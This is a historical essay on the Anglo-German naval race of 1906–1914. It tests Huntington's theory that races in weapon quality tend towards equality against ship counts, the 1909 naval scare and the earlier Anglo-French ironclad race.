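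He accepted that a 60% lead in dreadnoughts was enough for Britain only while the older ships kept their value, and that the lead would have to rise as they declined. Suppose that in the invented example the leader has 45 old ships, the rival has 15 old and 15 new ones, and the leader wants to be twice as strong overall. It then needs 30 − 15*d* new ships, which is 15 at a *d* of 1, between 22 and 23 at 0.5, and 30 at 0. The leader can therefore keep the same overall ratio through a reset, but it may need up to twice as many new ships.

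In March 1913 a member of Parliament, Mr Middlemore, asked how far Churchill would raise the 60%. He pointed out that by 1916 Britain's lead in pre-dreadnoughts under the same age limit would shrink from 12 ships to 3, with 17 against 14. Churchill confirmed the figures for March 1913 but put off answering the question. Part of the sudden drop came from the method of counting, because the age limit counts a ship fully until it is 15 years old and not at all afterwards.

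### Huntington's argument that races in quality tend towards equality

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) turned the idea of a reset into a general theory. He distinguished races in quantity, in which each side adds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better kinds. He compared a race in quantity to a marathon, in which the side with more resources and determination builds a lead that it rarely loses, and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from "a fresh starting line". He concluded that races in quality tend towards equality whatever the two sides intend, and that this tendency is stronger the faster new weapons arrive.

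He gave two reasons why a leader could not win every dash. First, rivals invent things at nearly the same time. Before the First World War, private firms sold their designs to any government that wanted them. Later, when governments did the research in secret, separate laboratories working on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but by his account it was only ten months behind with the hydrogen bomb. Second, a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity, and by then the rival has heard of it and started its own.

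His best evidence is the mid-nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the battleships of the day, and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain was ahead again by 1861, 53 to 35, but France had moved on to ironclads, warships with iron armour. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or building and Britain had 7. By 1866 Britain led 19 to 13.

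These figures support only part of the theory. New technology twice wiped out Britain's lead, but each time the lead returned within a few years to nearly its old level of about three to two. A reset can level the two fleets without making the two countries build equally fast. Huntington himself says that innovation favours the weaker side "at least temporarily" and that its later effects depend on other factors, including Britain's greater industrial resources.

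By the same formula, more frequent innovation reduces the leader's margin in ships but does not bring the ratio between the fleets any closer to 1. Suppose again that the leader builds 4 ships a year and the rival 3, that each new type makes all earlier ships worthless, and that both sides start building it at the same time. The leader's margin never exceeds 5 ships if a new type appears every five years, or 2 if one appears every two years, but the ratio is 1.33 throughout. If old ships keep 0.7 of their value at each change, the margin recovers to about 17 ships just before each new five-yearly type, and the ratio still tends to 1.33. To bring the ratio to 1, the rival has to build as fast as the leader or start the new type first, as France did.

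### What Huntington made of the Dreadnought

The *Dreadnought* fits the theory imperfectly. Huntington thought the all-big-gun ship was inevitable and that Fisher was right to build it first. Germany gained ground, but by his figures its dreadnoughts and battlecruisers together peaked at 64% of Britain's in 1911. By 1912 Britain's lead in the new type was beyond challenge. He attributed this to the pace of innovation. If Germany had brought out a "super-dreadnought" in 1909, he argued, Britain would have had to start again and could never have established that lead.

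A super-dreadnought came soon afterwards, but Britain built it, the *Orion*, and kept its lead. Huntington's example depends on Germany building one first and on the older dreadnoughts becoming nearly worthless. The second condition seems unlikely, since the *Dreadnought* kept roughly three quarters of its value against the *Orion*.

Huntington made the same assumption about the pre-dreadnoughts when he wrote that British superiority fell by 40 or 50%, and most of that fall comes from setting *d* to zero. His figures for 1908 are 63 British pre-dreadnoughts to 26 German, a ratio of 2.42, and 12 British dreadnoughts authorised to 9 German, a ratio of 1.33, which is 45% lower. The dreadnought figures appear to include battlecruisers. But this compares old ships alone with new ships alone. With both types in the formula, the ratio is 2.07 at a *d* of 0.71, a fall of 15%. Even at Bellairs's one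 third, it is 1.87, a fall of 23%.

McKenna had also compared only dreadnoughts in March 1909, when he warned the Commons that Germany might have 17 by April 1912 instead of 13. A letter in The Spectator (1909) objected to this comparison.

Huntington also quotes a British expert who said that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. If every old ship loses the same fraction of its value, the ratio between the old fleets stays the same. Britain's loss of 75 ships would affect the ratio only once new ships began to replace them, and only to the extent that Germany's share of the new ships was larger than its share of the old ones.

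### Objections to the theory

Later writers have questioned whether rivals innovate at nearly the same time. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, accept that Imperial Germany could build a ship comparable to the *Dreadnought*. They argue that weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money, and they cite China's difficulty in matching American fighter aircraft. If they are right, the head start in the formula has become longer, and a new weapon may widen a leader's advantage. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, offers the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as a possible example. Had it worked, it might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal and left the United States dominant. In the formula, *d* would then have been much lower for the Soviet Union than for the United States.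 The programme did not succeed, so it shows only that such a case is possible.

Huntington also claimed that races in quality lead to equality and so are less likely to end in war. This claim has drawn objections too. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modelled a missile war between two countries and found that a race in quality could make a crisis less stable. They concluded that the large numbers of missiles the superpowers built in the 1960s and 1970s had helped insure them against improvements in quality. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, replied that their results rested on questionable assumptions about when a country would launch a nuclear attack. Like Churchill's point about old battleships, the insurance argument holds that a large stock limits the damage from a rival's better weapon as long as the stock keeps some of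 its value.

The historian Hew Strachan doubts that arms races of either kind cause many wars. In the conversation *Hew Strachan* (Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026), he says that countries seldom go to war just to use a technical advantage, even though such advantages soon disappear. The Soviet Union's armoured force, for example, was the largest and most advanced in the world in 1939 but soon became outdated. He also denies that the Anglo-German naval race caused the First World War. If he is right, whether a race tends towards equality may matter less for peace than Huntington believed, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

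### A test on American and Soviet arms

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), Colonel Richard Jennings of the US Army tested the theory on the Cold War. He first gave Huntington's terms measurable definitions. A race in quantity required one side's arms to grow by an average of at least 5% a year for three years or more, with a matching rise on the other side soon afterwards and growing fear between the two. A race in quality required new kinds of weapon, rather than small improvements, to replace the old about every five years.

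He then charted the years from 1945 to 1973, using measures that included total defence spending and its share of the economy, the size of the armed forces, and the numbers of bombers, missiles and warheads. To measure fear, he used American opinion polls, since he had none from the Soviet Union. He left out half of the extra American spending on the Korean and Vietnam wars, and he had to rely on Western estimates for most Soviet figures.

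Jennings found an intense race in quantity from 1949 to 1953 and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. After that, the build-up was largely Soviet. Strategic weapons had gone through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, about one every 4.7 years, which met his test for a race in quality. The two sides had reached rough parity in nuclear weapons, and tensions had eased. He concluded that the results gave Huntington qualified support, because other things could also explain the calmer relations, including the Soviet Union's need to keep forces on its border with China and each superpower's new ability to destroy the other.

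Some of the weapons are also hard to assign to one kind of race. In the late 1960s the United States began to fit missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. Jennings notes that one could count this as a new kind of weapon or as more warheads.

A more serious problem is that his evidence on parity does not fit Huntington's explanation of it. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the total number of intercontinental bombers and missiles in 1970. The Americans had begun to cut their bombers in 1963 and had stopped adding missiles in 1967, while the Soviet total kept rising until 1973. The United States still had more warheads and better technology after all six changes. The Soviet Union drew level mainly by continuing to build after the United States had stopped.

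## How far Germany closed the gap between 1906 and 1914

Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Many naval strategists of his day believed that a fleet of that relative size had an even chance in battle. According to Sandhaus, Tirpitz cited this belief to critics who feared that Britain would destroy the fleet before it was ready, and argued that the danger would last only until Germany reached two-thirds. Britain would then have 1.5 ships for each German one. So "near-equal terms" could mean that the two navies had almost the same number of ships, or only that Britain's lead fell to about 1.5 to 1, which would have satisfied Tirpitz.

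### Germany's answer to the new ship

The historian Michael Epkenhans argues that Tirpitz at first saw the *Dreadnought* as a "golden opportunity" because both navies would start from "point zero". In *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*, a review of the book that contains this argument, Ferreiro adds that Tirpitz came to regret his decision as Britain outspent and outbuilt Germany. After the war, however, Tirpitz (1920) wrote in *England and the German Fleet*, an extract from his memoirs, that the British had forced the new ships on Germany and every other navy. He was defending his programme after Germany's defeat, so he had good reason to present it as a response to Britain.

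Tirpitz did not rush to exploit the opportunity. The Kaiser and the Navy League, a pressure group, wanted a much larger fleet, but Tirpitz resisted them and even offered to resign. In 1906 he asked the Reichstag, the German parliament, for six large cruisers it had refused in 1900 and for the extra money dreadnoughts would cost. *Obstacles, Success, and Risks* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes a memorandum of November 1905 in which his main aim was to secure three large ships a year indefinitely, under a law that would limit the Reichstag's control over the money.

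German yards were slow to start building dreadnoughts. Germany's 1905 programme still consisted of pre-dreadnoughts. The budget year for its first two dreadnoughts, the *Nassau* and the *Westfalen*, opened in April 1906, but the yards did not lay their keels until July and August 1907, according to Sandhaus's list of ships. They had begun two ships of the next year's programme in June. Sandhaus attributes the delay to the time needed to draw up new designs. By June 1907, twenty months after Portsmouth laid the *Dreadnought*'s keel, Britain had begun eight ships of the new kind, including three battlecruisers. Germany finished the *Nassau* in October 1909, nearly three years after the *Dreadnought* was finished, and by then Britain had eight ships of the new kind in service.

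The first German dreadnoughts, the four *Nassaus* and the four *Helgolands* that followed, also lacked the British ship's turbines and used piston engines instead. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, German battleships first had turbines in the *Kaiser* class, which the yards began to deliver in 1912. Only one German firm could make large turbines.

The size of the new ships caused further problems. Seligmann points out in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that many of the slips German yards had used for battleships could not launch one as large as the *Dreadnought*. The Kiel Canal, which let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without rounding Denmark, was also too small. Tirpitz believed that the Admiralty had counted on this when it chose the design. The Reichstag paid to widen the canal, but the work was not finished until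 June 1914, so German dreadnoughts could not use it for almost five years.

The German naval budget rose from 259 million marks (about £13 million) in 1906 to 419 million (about £21 million) in 1909. The imperial government had few taxes of its own and borrowed heavily. Its debt grew from about 3.2 billion marks in 1905 to 4.8 billion in 1910, according to Seligmann and Epkenhans. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow proposed tax reforms to help pay for the navy, and resigned in July 1909 after the Reichstag rejected them.

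Germany nevertheless sped up. A law of 1908 cut the age at which the navy replaced a battleship from 25 years to 20. This raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four until 1911, after which it was due to fall to two. Imitating Fisher, Germany used the same law to turn the twenty large cruisers in its programme into battlecruisers, which were fit for a battle fleet. By Sandhaus's count, this raised the planned number of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) from 38 to 58, although Tirpitz later wrote, correctly, that the law did not increase the total number of ships.

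### What each country ordered and finished

British orders, meanwhile, fell. In its last months, the Conservative government recommended four capital ships a year. The Liberals, many of whom had campaigned for lower spending on arms, won the election of January 1906. They ordered three ships that year, three in 1907 and two in 1908. The naval budget fell from £38.5 million in the Conservatives' last year to £34.3 million in 1907–08.

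Fisher and the Admiralty themselves proposed the two-ship programme. In December 1907 Britain had nine of the new ships built or under construction and Germany had four, so the Admiralty did not think it could justify more than two. Britain's head start made the cuts easier to defend. Some members of the Cabinet thought even two ships were too many.

The table below follows Sandhaus's list. It includes battlecruisers but leaves out the *Blücher*, a German hybrid that Britain counted as a battlecruiser and Germany did not. The British figure comes first in each pair. Orders are for the budget year beginning that April, and the other columns are for calendar years.

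| Year | Ordered | Finished in the year | Total begun by year's end | Total finished by year's end | Ratio of finished ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | – |
| 1906 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 1 and 0 | – |
| 1907 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 9 and 4 | 1 and 0 | – |
| 1908 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 10 and 9 | 4 and 0 | – |
| 1909 | 10 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 16 and 11 | 8 and 2 | 4.00 |
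| 1910 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 22 and 16 | 10 and 5 | 2.00 |
| 1911 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 27 and 20 | 14 and 9 | 1.56 |
| 1912 | 5 and 2 | 7 and 4 | 34 and 23 | 21 and 13 | 1.62 |
| 1913 | 5 and 3 | 6 and 4 | 40 and 26 | 27 and 17 | 1.59 |
| 1914, to June | – | 2 and 0 | 42 and 26 | 29 and 17 | 1.71 |

The ten British ships of 1909 are the famous eight, plus one each paid for by Australia and New Zealand.

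Germany came closest to matching Britain in the number of capital ships laid down. By the end of 1908 it had laid down nine to Britain's ten, a British-to-German ratio of 1.11. Britain had laid down only one that year, while Germany had laid down five. A year later Britain led by 16 to 11. Its lead peaked at 22 to 12 in June 1910, but the ratio was between about 1.35 and 1.5 at the end of each year from 1909 to 1912.

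Finished ships are a better guide to what each navy could have used in a war. Counted at year-end, Germany came closest in 1911, when it had 64% as many finished ships as Britain, the same peak that Huntington found. Germany briefly came closer between year-ends, in October 1912, when it had 13 finished ships to Britain's 18, or 1.38 British ships for each German one. Britain finished three more the next month, which brought the ratio back to 1.62. Britain's lead in number of ships was smallest in September 1911, when it had 13 and Germany had 9.

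With numbers this small, one wrong date can change the result. The printed list gives August 1912 as the completion date of the German *Prinzregent Luitpold*, 22 months after its keel was laid. Two sister ships begun a few months earlier took 34 and 36 months, so the table uses August 1913, on the assumption that the printed year is wrong. If the printed date is right, Britain had 18 ships to Germany's 14 in October 1912, a ratio of 1.29. The date for the British *Neptune*, November 1911, may also be wrong. It implies a building time of 34 months, while two battleships that Britain began six months later took about 24. If the *Neptune* was ready by September 1911, Britain's smallest margin was five ships, not four.

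Germany never came near equality with Britain in finished ships, but it reached Tirpitz's target of two-thirds of British strength three times before the war: in the autumn of 1911, from August to October 1912, and from July to September 1913. Each time it fell back below two-thirds within two or three months.

*The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold 2023), a study of competition between great powers, gives a longer series, covering 1875 to 1915. It uses figures from *The Statesman's Yearbook*, an annual almanac, and counts only the battleships and battlecruisers that ranked as first-rate each year. A ship drops out of the count once the yearbook no longer lists it as first-rate. Britain had 39 first-rate ships to Germany's 8 in 1898, a ratio of almost five. The ratio averaged 1.66 from 1906 to 1915. It was 2 in 1910, 1.48 in 1914 and 1.57 in 1915.

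Skold's figure for 1914 is well below the 1.71 in the table. Skold's figure is exactly the ratio of 31 ships to 21, but by Sandhaus's dates the two navies did not reach roughly those totals until October 1914, so the yearbook probably included some ships that were still fitting out.

Skold also counted all large seagoing warships, first-rate or not, which is a better measure of how the *Dreadnought* affected the balance. On this count, Britain's lead fell from a peak of 6.28 to 1 in 1902 to an average of 1.77 from 1904 onwards, and was still 1.75 in 1913. Much of the fall came before anyone had begun a dreadnought. Skold warns that his source changed its categories over time, and the sudden drop seems partly due to those changes. Still, the 1913 figure does not suggest a lasting decline after 1906.

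### The scare of 1909

The near-tie in ships begun led to a political crisis early in 1909. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 capital ships by the spring of 1912, the total of all German programmes up to 1909–10. It now feared that Germany would have 17 or even 21, which would require German yards to also finish the next one or two years' programmes, of four ships each, by then. Britain had 12 ships built or building in February 1909. Ordering six more would give it 18 in 1912, just ahead of 17, but ordering only four would leave it behind with 16.

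Seligmann traces the alarm to intelligence that the Admiralty had collected since 1905 on how fast Germany could build. Commander Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the German yards in 1906 and concluded that they could build nine of the largest battleships and three battlecruisers within two years and nine months. This caused little alarm in London, because the supply of heavy guns and their mountings limited output. A dreadnought's turrets were so complex that the guns and mountings took longer to make than the ship itself. A country that wanted to build many dreadnoughts quickly therefore needed gun factories to match its shipyards.

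Germany's heavy naval guns came mainly from one company, Krupp, so the Admiralty watched its works at Essen. The works grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. Dumas learned on a visit in 1907 that two new workshops, each covering 22,000 square metres, were being built solely for government orders. In July 1908 Captain Slade, by then head of naval intelligence, thought that once the new plant was working, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier an Admiralty report had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after the order.

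Slade had estimated what Germany could do, but the Admiralty became seriously worried only when reports suggested that Germany was doing it. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme, about six months early. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that yards were collecting material. Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, then tried to visit the Schichau yard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw the beginnings of a large battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

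Most of this was true. At the end of March, Tirpitz told the Reichstag that the navy had promised contracts for the battleship *Oldenburg* and the battlecruiser *Goeben* the previous autumn to get a better price. He said Schichau had started early to avoid dismissing workers. The navy still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. It got the ships in May and July 1912, after about 37 and 39 months. Germany had only ten dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, and did not reach 21 until after the war had begun.

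The Admiralty wrongly assumed that an early start meant early delivery. Seligmann finds that German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, and gives two main reasons. The navy's purchasing system led to hasty design changes and late inspections. Krupp and one partner supplied nearly all the armour, had no competitors, and often delivered late. British officers had good reports on the factories but seem to have known little about these delays.

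Some of the evidence also had a more ordinary explanation. An Argentine commission that visited Essen in 1909 told the Admiralty that about a hundred large naval guns were nearly ready. That was enough for eight to ten dreadnoughts at ten to twelve guns each, and Germany openly had nine under construction at the end of 1908. Seligmann cites an estimate that Krupp could make four heavy guns a month in 1914. If all of them went to the navy, they would arm four or five ships a year, about half of what Slade had predicted.

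Historians have disagreed about whether the Admiralty believed its own warnings. Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes a once-fashionable view that naval lobbyists had manufactured the scare to reverse the cuts. One informant, H. H. Mulliner, managed a company that stood to gain from new orders, but the Admiralty distrusted him for that reason and had better sources. McKenna had made his name by opposing higher defence spending, and he risked his career by demanding more ships. An internal naval handbook still described the early contracts as fact in January 1913, after the budget had been settled. This is good evidence that the Admiralty was sincere, but not that it judged the reports well. Seligmann accepts that it consistently read them in the worst light.

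Some of the Cabinet wanted four ships and others wanted at least six. They compromised on four at once and four more if Germany's building made them necessary. In July the Cabinet decided to build the second four. According to Sandhaus, new Italian and Austro-Hungarian dreadnoughts contributed to that decision, along with the scare about Germany.

### What the yards could build

The results contradict both of the Admiralty's estimates. British yards laid down ten capital ships in the twelve months from July 1909 and finished nine in the twelve months from November 1912. Sandhaus puts the British limit at eight a year rather than six, and also attributes it to the supply of heavy guns. The yards exceeded even eight, though most of the ships took more than two years to build. The estimate of six may have been too cautious, or the gun factories may have expanded once the orders arrived.

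Germany never finished more than five capital ships in any twelve months before the war. Its yards may have been able to build more, since the government never ordered more than four in a year. They also took longer to build each ship than British yards did, though this mattered less than the number of orders. Among ships ordered up to 1911–12, the median time from keel laying to completion was about 28 months in Britain and 33 in Germany, excluding two German ships with doubtful dates.

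The orders of 1909 immediately affected Tirpitz. In May he came close to admitting to a colleague that Germany had lost the race, and said that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations with Britain.

### A new standard and the balance in 1914

In April 1909, during the scare, the Admiralty replaced the two-power standard with a lead of 60% over Germany in capital ships. The new rule was easier to meet. A fleet 60% larger than Germany's could match the combined fleets of Germany and a second power only if the second fleet was no more than 60% as strong as Germany's. The new rule also left out the growing navies of friendly or distant countries, which the old rule in principle included.

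The two governments disagreed on numbers in negotiations over the next months. In January 1909 Tirpitz had proposed that Britain build four capital ships a year to Germany's three, a ratio of 1.33. By November he was offering 16 to 11 over five years, or 1.45. Sandhaus thinks the two sides could have agreed if numbers had been the only issue. But the German government also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain would not give up its understandings with France and Russia.

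Germany then slowed down, ordering two capital ships in 1912 and three in 1913, while Britain ordered five each year. 1914-1918-online lists 29 British and 17 German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers at the outbreak of war. Sandhaus's dates give the same totals for the end of June 1914, and Germany finished one more ship in July. Based on those totals, Britain's lead was 71%, comfortably above the Admiralty's target. Without battlecruisers, the count was 20 to 13, a lead of 54%.

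The war began at a good moment for Britain, because its lead was about to narrow. At the end of June, Britain had 13 ships under construction and Germany had nine, but Germany's were closer to completion. By the end of November, Germany had finished five of them and Britain three. If neither side had lost or given away a ship, Britain would then have had 32 and Germany 22, a ratio of 1.45. These figures exclude the foreign battleships in British yards that Britain took over when war broke out.

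None of these counts allows for the quality of the ships. *The Statesman's Yearbook* began to list super-dreadnoughts separately in 1912 and, as Skold notes, listed none for Germany. German designers placed more emphasis on protection and followed a rule that the main armour belt should be as thick as the calibre of the ship's heavy guns. British ships generally had heavier guns and German ships thicker armour, so it is hard to say which side a count adjusted for quality would favour.

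### How much was the ship and how much the budget

Germany was already catching up between 1900 and 1904, when Britain laid down only 1.3 battleships for each German one. From 1905 to 1913, Britain ordered 42 capital ships to Germany's 26, or 1.62 for each German one. Excluding the four ships Britain ordered in 1905, when Germany ordered none, the ratio was 1.46. Britain therefore outbuilt Germany by a higher ratio in the new type of ship than it recently had in the old one.

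In 1912 Britain had 31 pre-dreadnoughts under fifteen years old to Germany's 19, a ratio of 1.63. At the end of that year the ratio in finished dreadnoughts and battlecruisers was 1.62. Because the two ratios were almost the same, Britain's overall ratio was about 1.6 whatever an old ship was worth. But the *Dreadnought* did reduce Britain's absolute lead by making old ships less valuable. That lead was 20 ships if old ships count in full, the equivalent of about 16 or 17 new ships if each old one is worth 0.71 of a new one, and 8 if old ships count for nothing.

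The value assigned to the old ships mattered more a few weeks earlier, in October 1912, when Britain's lead was at its lowest. Britain's ratio to Germany was then 1.38 counting only new ships and about 1.51 with pre-dreadnoughts valued at 0.71. Even then, leaving out the old ships lowered the ratio by only about 0.13.

The budget cuts had a larger effect on the number of new ships. Ordering four a year from 1906 to 1908 would have given Britain twelve ships instead of eight. At the usual building speed, it would have finished the extra four by about September 1911, when its lead would have been 17 to 9 (a ratio of 1.89) instead of 13 to 9. The 1909 orders made up the shortfall, bringing the total for the five programmes from 1905 to 1909 to 20 ships, or four a year, excluding those that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The Liberals had delayed four ships by one to three years, and Germany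 came closest to Britain while those ships were missing.

But the effects of the ship and the budget are hard to separate completely. A government elected to save money would probably have cut the programme whatever type of battleship it was ordering. If the old ships had kept their full value, the four missing ships would have been a small part of a fleet of fifty or sixty battleships. Counting only dreadnoughts, they were almost a quarter of what Britain could have had in September 1911. The new type made the balance depend much more on recent budgets, and Britain had chosen to spend less in those years.

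## Whether Britain could have kept its lead by waiting

The cuts of 1906 to 1908 left Britain with fewer ships for a few years, but critics of the *Dreadnought* usually object to the earlier decision to build it. They argue that Britain could have kept ordering pre-dreadnoughts and retained the full benefit of its large fleet. They are right only if, in 1905, Britain's rivals were not close to building a dreadnought of their own, Britain could have responded quickly if one of them had started, and waiting would have done little harm in the meantime.

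The critics also assume that the new type destroyed most of the value of the old ships, which makes waiting look less safe. If Balfour was right that four dreadnoughts together would be almost invulnerable to any existing fleet, a rival that finished four first could have defeated the Royal Navy while British yards were still building the reply. If an old ship instead had a residual value (*d*) of about 0.71, four foreign dreadnoughts were worth only five or six pre-dreadnoughts, and Britain had enough of those to wait safely. But then Britain also lost much less by going first than the critics say. Their criticism is therefore strongest if rivals were far from building dreadnoughts, or if Britain could reply so fast that being second hardly mattered.

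### All-big-gun designs before the Dreadnought

The idea of an all-big-gun battleship was public by 1903. In that year's edition of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a naval annual, the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti described an ideal battleship for the British fleet, with twelve 12-inch guns and enough speed to overtake an enemy and force a fight. The same year, an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed a battleship with twelve 11-inch guns in a leading American naval journal. Angus Ross thinks it inconceivable that Fisher missed either article. According to Naval Gazing, Americans began considering the idea in 1901, and the British were working on it before Cuniberti's article appeared.

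Fisher had been considering similar ideas for as long as anyone. In 1900, while commanding the Mediterranean Fleet, he had William Gard, chief constructor at Malta dockyard, sketch a "cruiser battleship" called *Untakeable*. His early designs used 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns. According to Navy General Board, these fired faster than 12-inch guns but could still pierce most armour from beyond the effective range of 6-inch guns. Reginald Bacon, an officer on the design committee, later persuaded him to switch to 12-inch guns.

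Japan started building first, laying the keel of the *Satsuma* in May 1905, five months before Portsmouth laid the *Dreadnought*'s. Japan planned to give the ship twelve 12-inch guns but finished it in 1910 with only four, using 10-inch guns in place of the others. Herwig, in *New Course*, thinks the Japanese decision influenced Fisher's. It may have affected his timing, but he had already asked for a 21-knot battleship with guns of one calibre in May 1904, a year before Japan began the *Satsuma*.

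In March 1905 Congress authorised two battleships, the *South Carolina* class, with eight 12-inch guns each. All the guns were on the centreline, so each ship could fire all eight to either side, as many as the *Dreadnought* could fire of her ten. American yards did not lay the keels until December 1906, and they finished the ships in 1910. If the *Dreadnought* had never existed, these ships would have outgunned the pre-dreadnoughts by about as much as she did, but more than three years later.

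The American and Japanese ships would probably have caused less of a stir, though. The National Interest points out that the *South Carolina* had the hull of an American pre-dreadnought with rearranged guns, and piston engines instead of turbines. It could easily lead a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts, and neither the Americans nor the Japanese saw their new ships as a break with the past. Other navies might have treated such a ship as a better-armed battleship and still counted older battleships when comparing fleets.

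### Marder's inevitable ship and Brooks's objection

In his 1936 doctoral thesis, Arthur Marder, the American historian whose books shaped most later writing on Fisher's navy, asked whether the *Dreadnought* was a "blunder" or "genius". According to Navy General Board, he answered in a five-volume history, *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow*, which treated the ship as central to reforms that prepared the navy for the First World War. He also thought the type was inevitable. In Ross's summary of this view, Britain built the ship because other powers, above all Germany, were planning similar ones.

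In his 2007 article "Dreadnought: Blunder or Stroke of Genius?", John Brooks concluded that building the ship was closer to a blunder. He found that early in 1905 only the United States was working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and that it was a small one and progressing rather slowly. He also found that Germany considered no design with more than four 11-inch guns until news of the *Dreadnought* arrived. Japan's *Satsuma* is an exception to the first finding, although she was never completed as planned. The second finding matters more to the charge against Fisher, and it seriously weakens Marder's version of the inevitability argument, which depends most on Germany.

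The German navy had been experimenting with the opposite of Dreadnought's design, battleships that relied on many quick-firing guns of medium calibre. Tirpitz also had reason to avoid larger ships, because he would need money from the Reichstag both to build them and to widen the Kiel Canal. Without Dreadnought, he would probably have kept building pre-dreadnoughts for at least another year or two.

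Brooks does not reject the weaker claim that somebody would soon have built such a ship. In 1905 the most likely builders were the United States and Japan. Britain did not expect to fight either of them, and Japan had been its ally since 1902. If either had built the first one, Germany would still have got the idea, but the ship would not have threatened Britain directly while Britain prepared its own.

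The historian Charles Fairbanks went further than Brooks and argued that foreign competition was not a motive at all. Ross considers this too strong, given the articles by Cuniberti and Poundstone, but he agrees that the world's leading sea power is unlikely to have built the ship purely as a reaction to rivals. Their shared point is a poor argument against Marder, because reacting to others had been Admiralty policy for much of the previous century.

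Britain's general position in 1905 also supports Brooks, because it was a good time to wait for another country to make the next move. The two-power standard counted French and Russian battleships at face value, but the Admiralty's intelligence officers rated the two fleets lower. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* collects their reports. Admiral Custance, then head of naval intelligence, concluded in 1900 that the Russian navy was "an artificial production" that could not stand a long struggle at sea. Its Black Sea Fleet was laid up for eight months of every year, and Russian yards built so slowly that one class of battleships ordered in 1903 entered service in 1911. In France, a new navy minister who disliked battleships delayed for years the ones his predecessor had ordered. Neither navy wanted to operate with the other. Then Japan destroyed much of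 the Russian fleet.

### The policy of letting others innovate

*Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) describes how waiting used to work. The Victorian Admiralty deliberately kept its designs conservative and ordered ships in batches. Ships that British firms had built or owned carried 80 to 90% of the world's ocean trade, and the yards serving this trade could build complex warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. If a rival introduced something useful, the Admiralty could study it, copy or improve it, and still have more ships at sea than the rival.

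France did most of the innovating. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed to rely mainly on steam, and Britain then hurried to finish its own. Breemer (2011) calls Britain the "quick follower" in *The Great Race*.

Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, set out the case for waiting in 1858. He argued that because Britain had so large a navy, it was not in its interest to introduce a costly new class of warship until foreign powers forced it to by adopting one themselves. He added that once they did, Britain absolutely had to respond, a point that people who cite him against Fisher tend to forget.

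The necessity arose that same year, when France began the *Gloire* in March 1858. She was a wooden steamship with iron armour more than four inches thick. Walker played down the threat, expecting such ships to be unstable in heavy seas and better guns to defeat the armour soon. But Andrew Lambert notes in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that the Admiralty already had a design for an armoured frigate by that March. It had held back because it did not want to start a race, even though it expected to win one.

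Britain ordered the *Warrior* in May 1859. She had an iron hull, displaced about 9,100 tons to the *Gloire*'s 5,500, and was about a knot faster. France finished the *Gloire* in August 1860, and Britain finished the *Warrior* fourteen months later, in October 1861. France led in ironclads for several years, counting those under construction, and then fell behind. France ordered ten more in 1860 but didn't complete them until 1865 to 1867.

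France started the move to ironclads, but the change from wood to iron helped Britain by making France's advantage in timber matter less. In 1858 France had stockpiled about 133,000 loads of ship timber and Britain only 70,000. Britain, however, had a far larger ironworking industry, and it was the only one of the two that could seriously choose between building its ironclads of wood and of iron.

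Andrew Lambert treats the episode as a success for British policy. He argues that the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, never thought the French ironclads a serious threat, because Britain was always going to respond to them. Palmerston encouraged public alarm anyway, because it helped him fund the fortification of the dockyards. His Chancellor, William Gladstone, fought the spending for six years. The French emperor wanted ironclads mainly to pressure Britain into supporting his plans for Europe. In December 1861 he gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature, and the French programme declined.

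Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* makes the episode look less comfortable for Britain. The *Warrior*'s bow and stern had no armour, and Palmerston called the ship "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". The ship cost about a third more per ton than the estimate. The next two British ironclads were slower than the *Gloire* and less well protected. Early in 1861 the naval members of the Admiralty's board said they feared that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862, and Fuller thinks they were sincere. To catch up, the Admiralty put armour on half-built wooden battleships.

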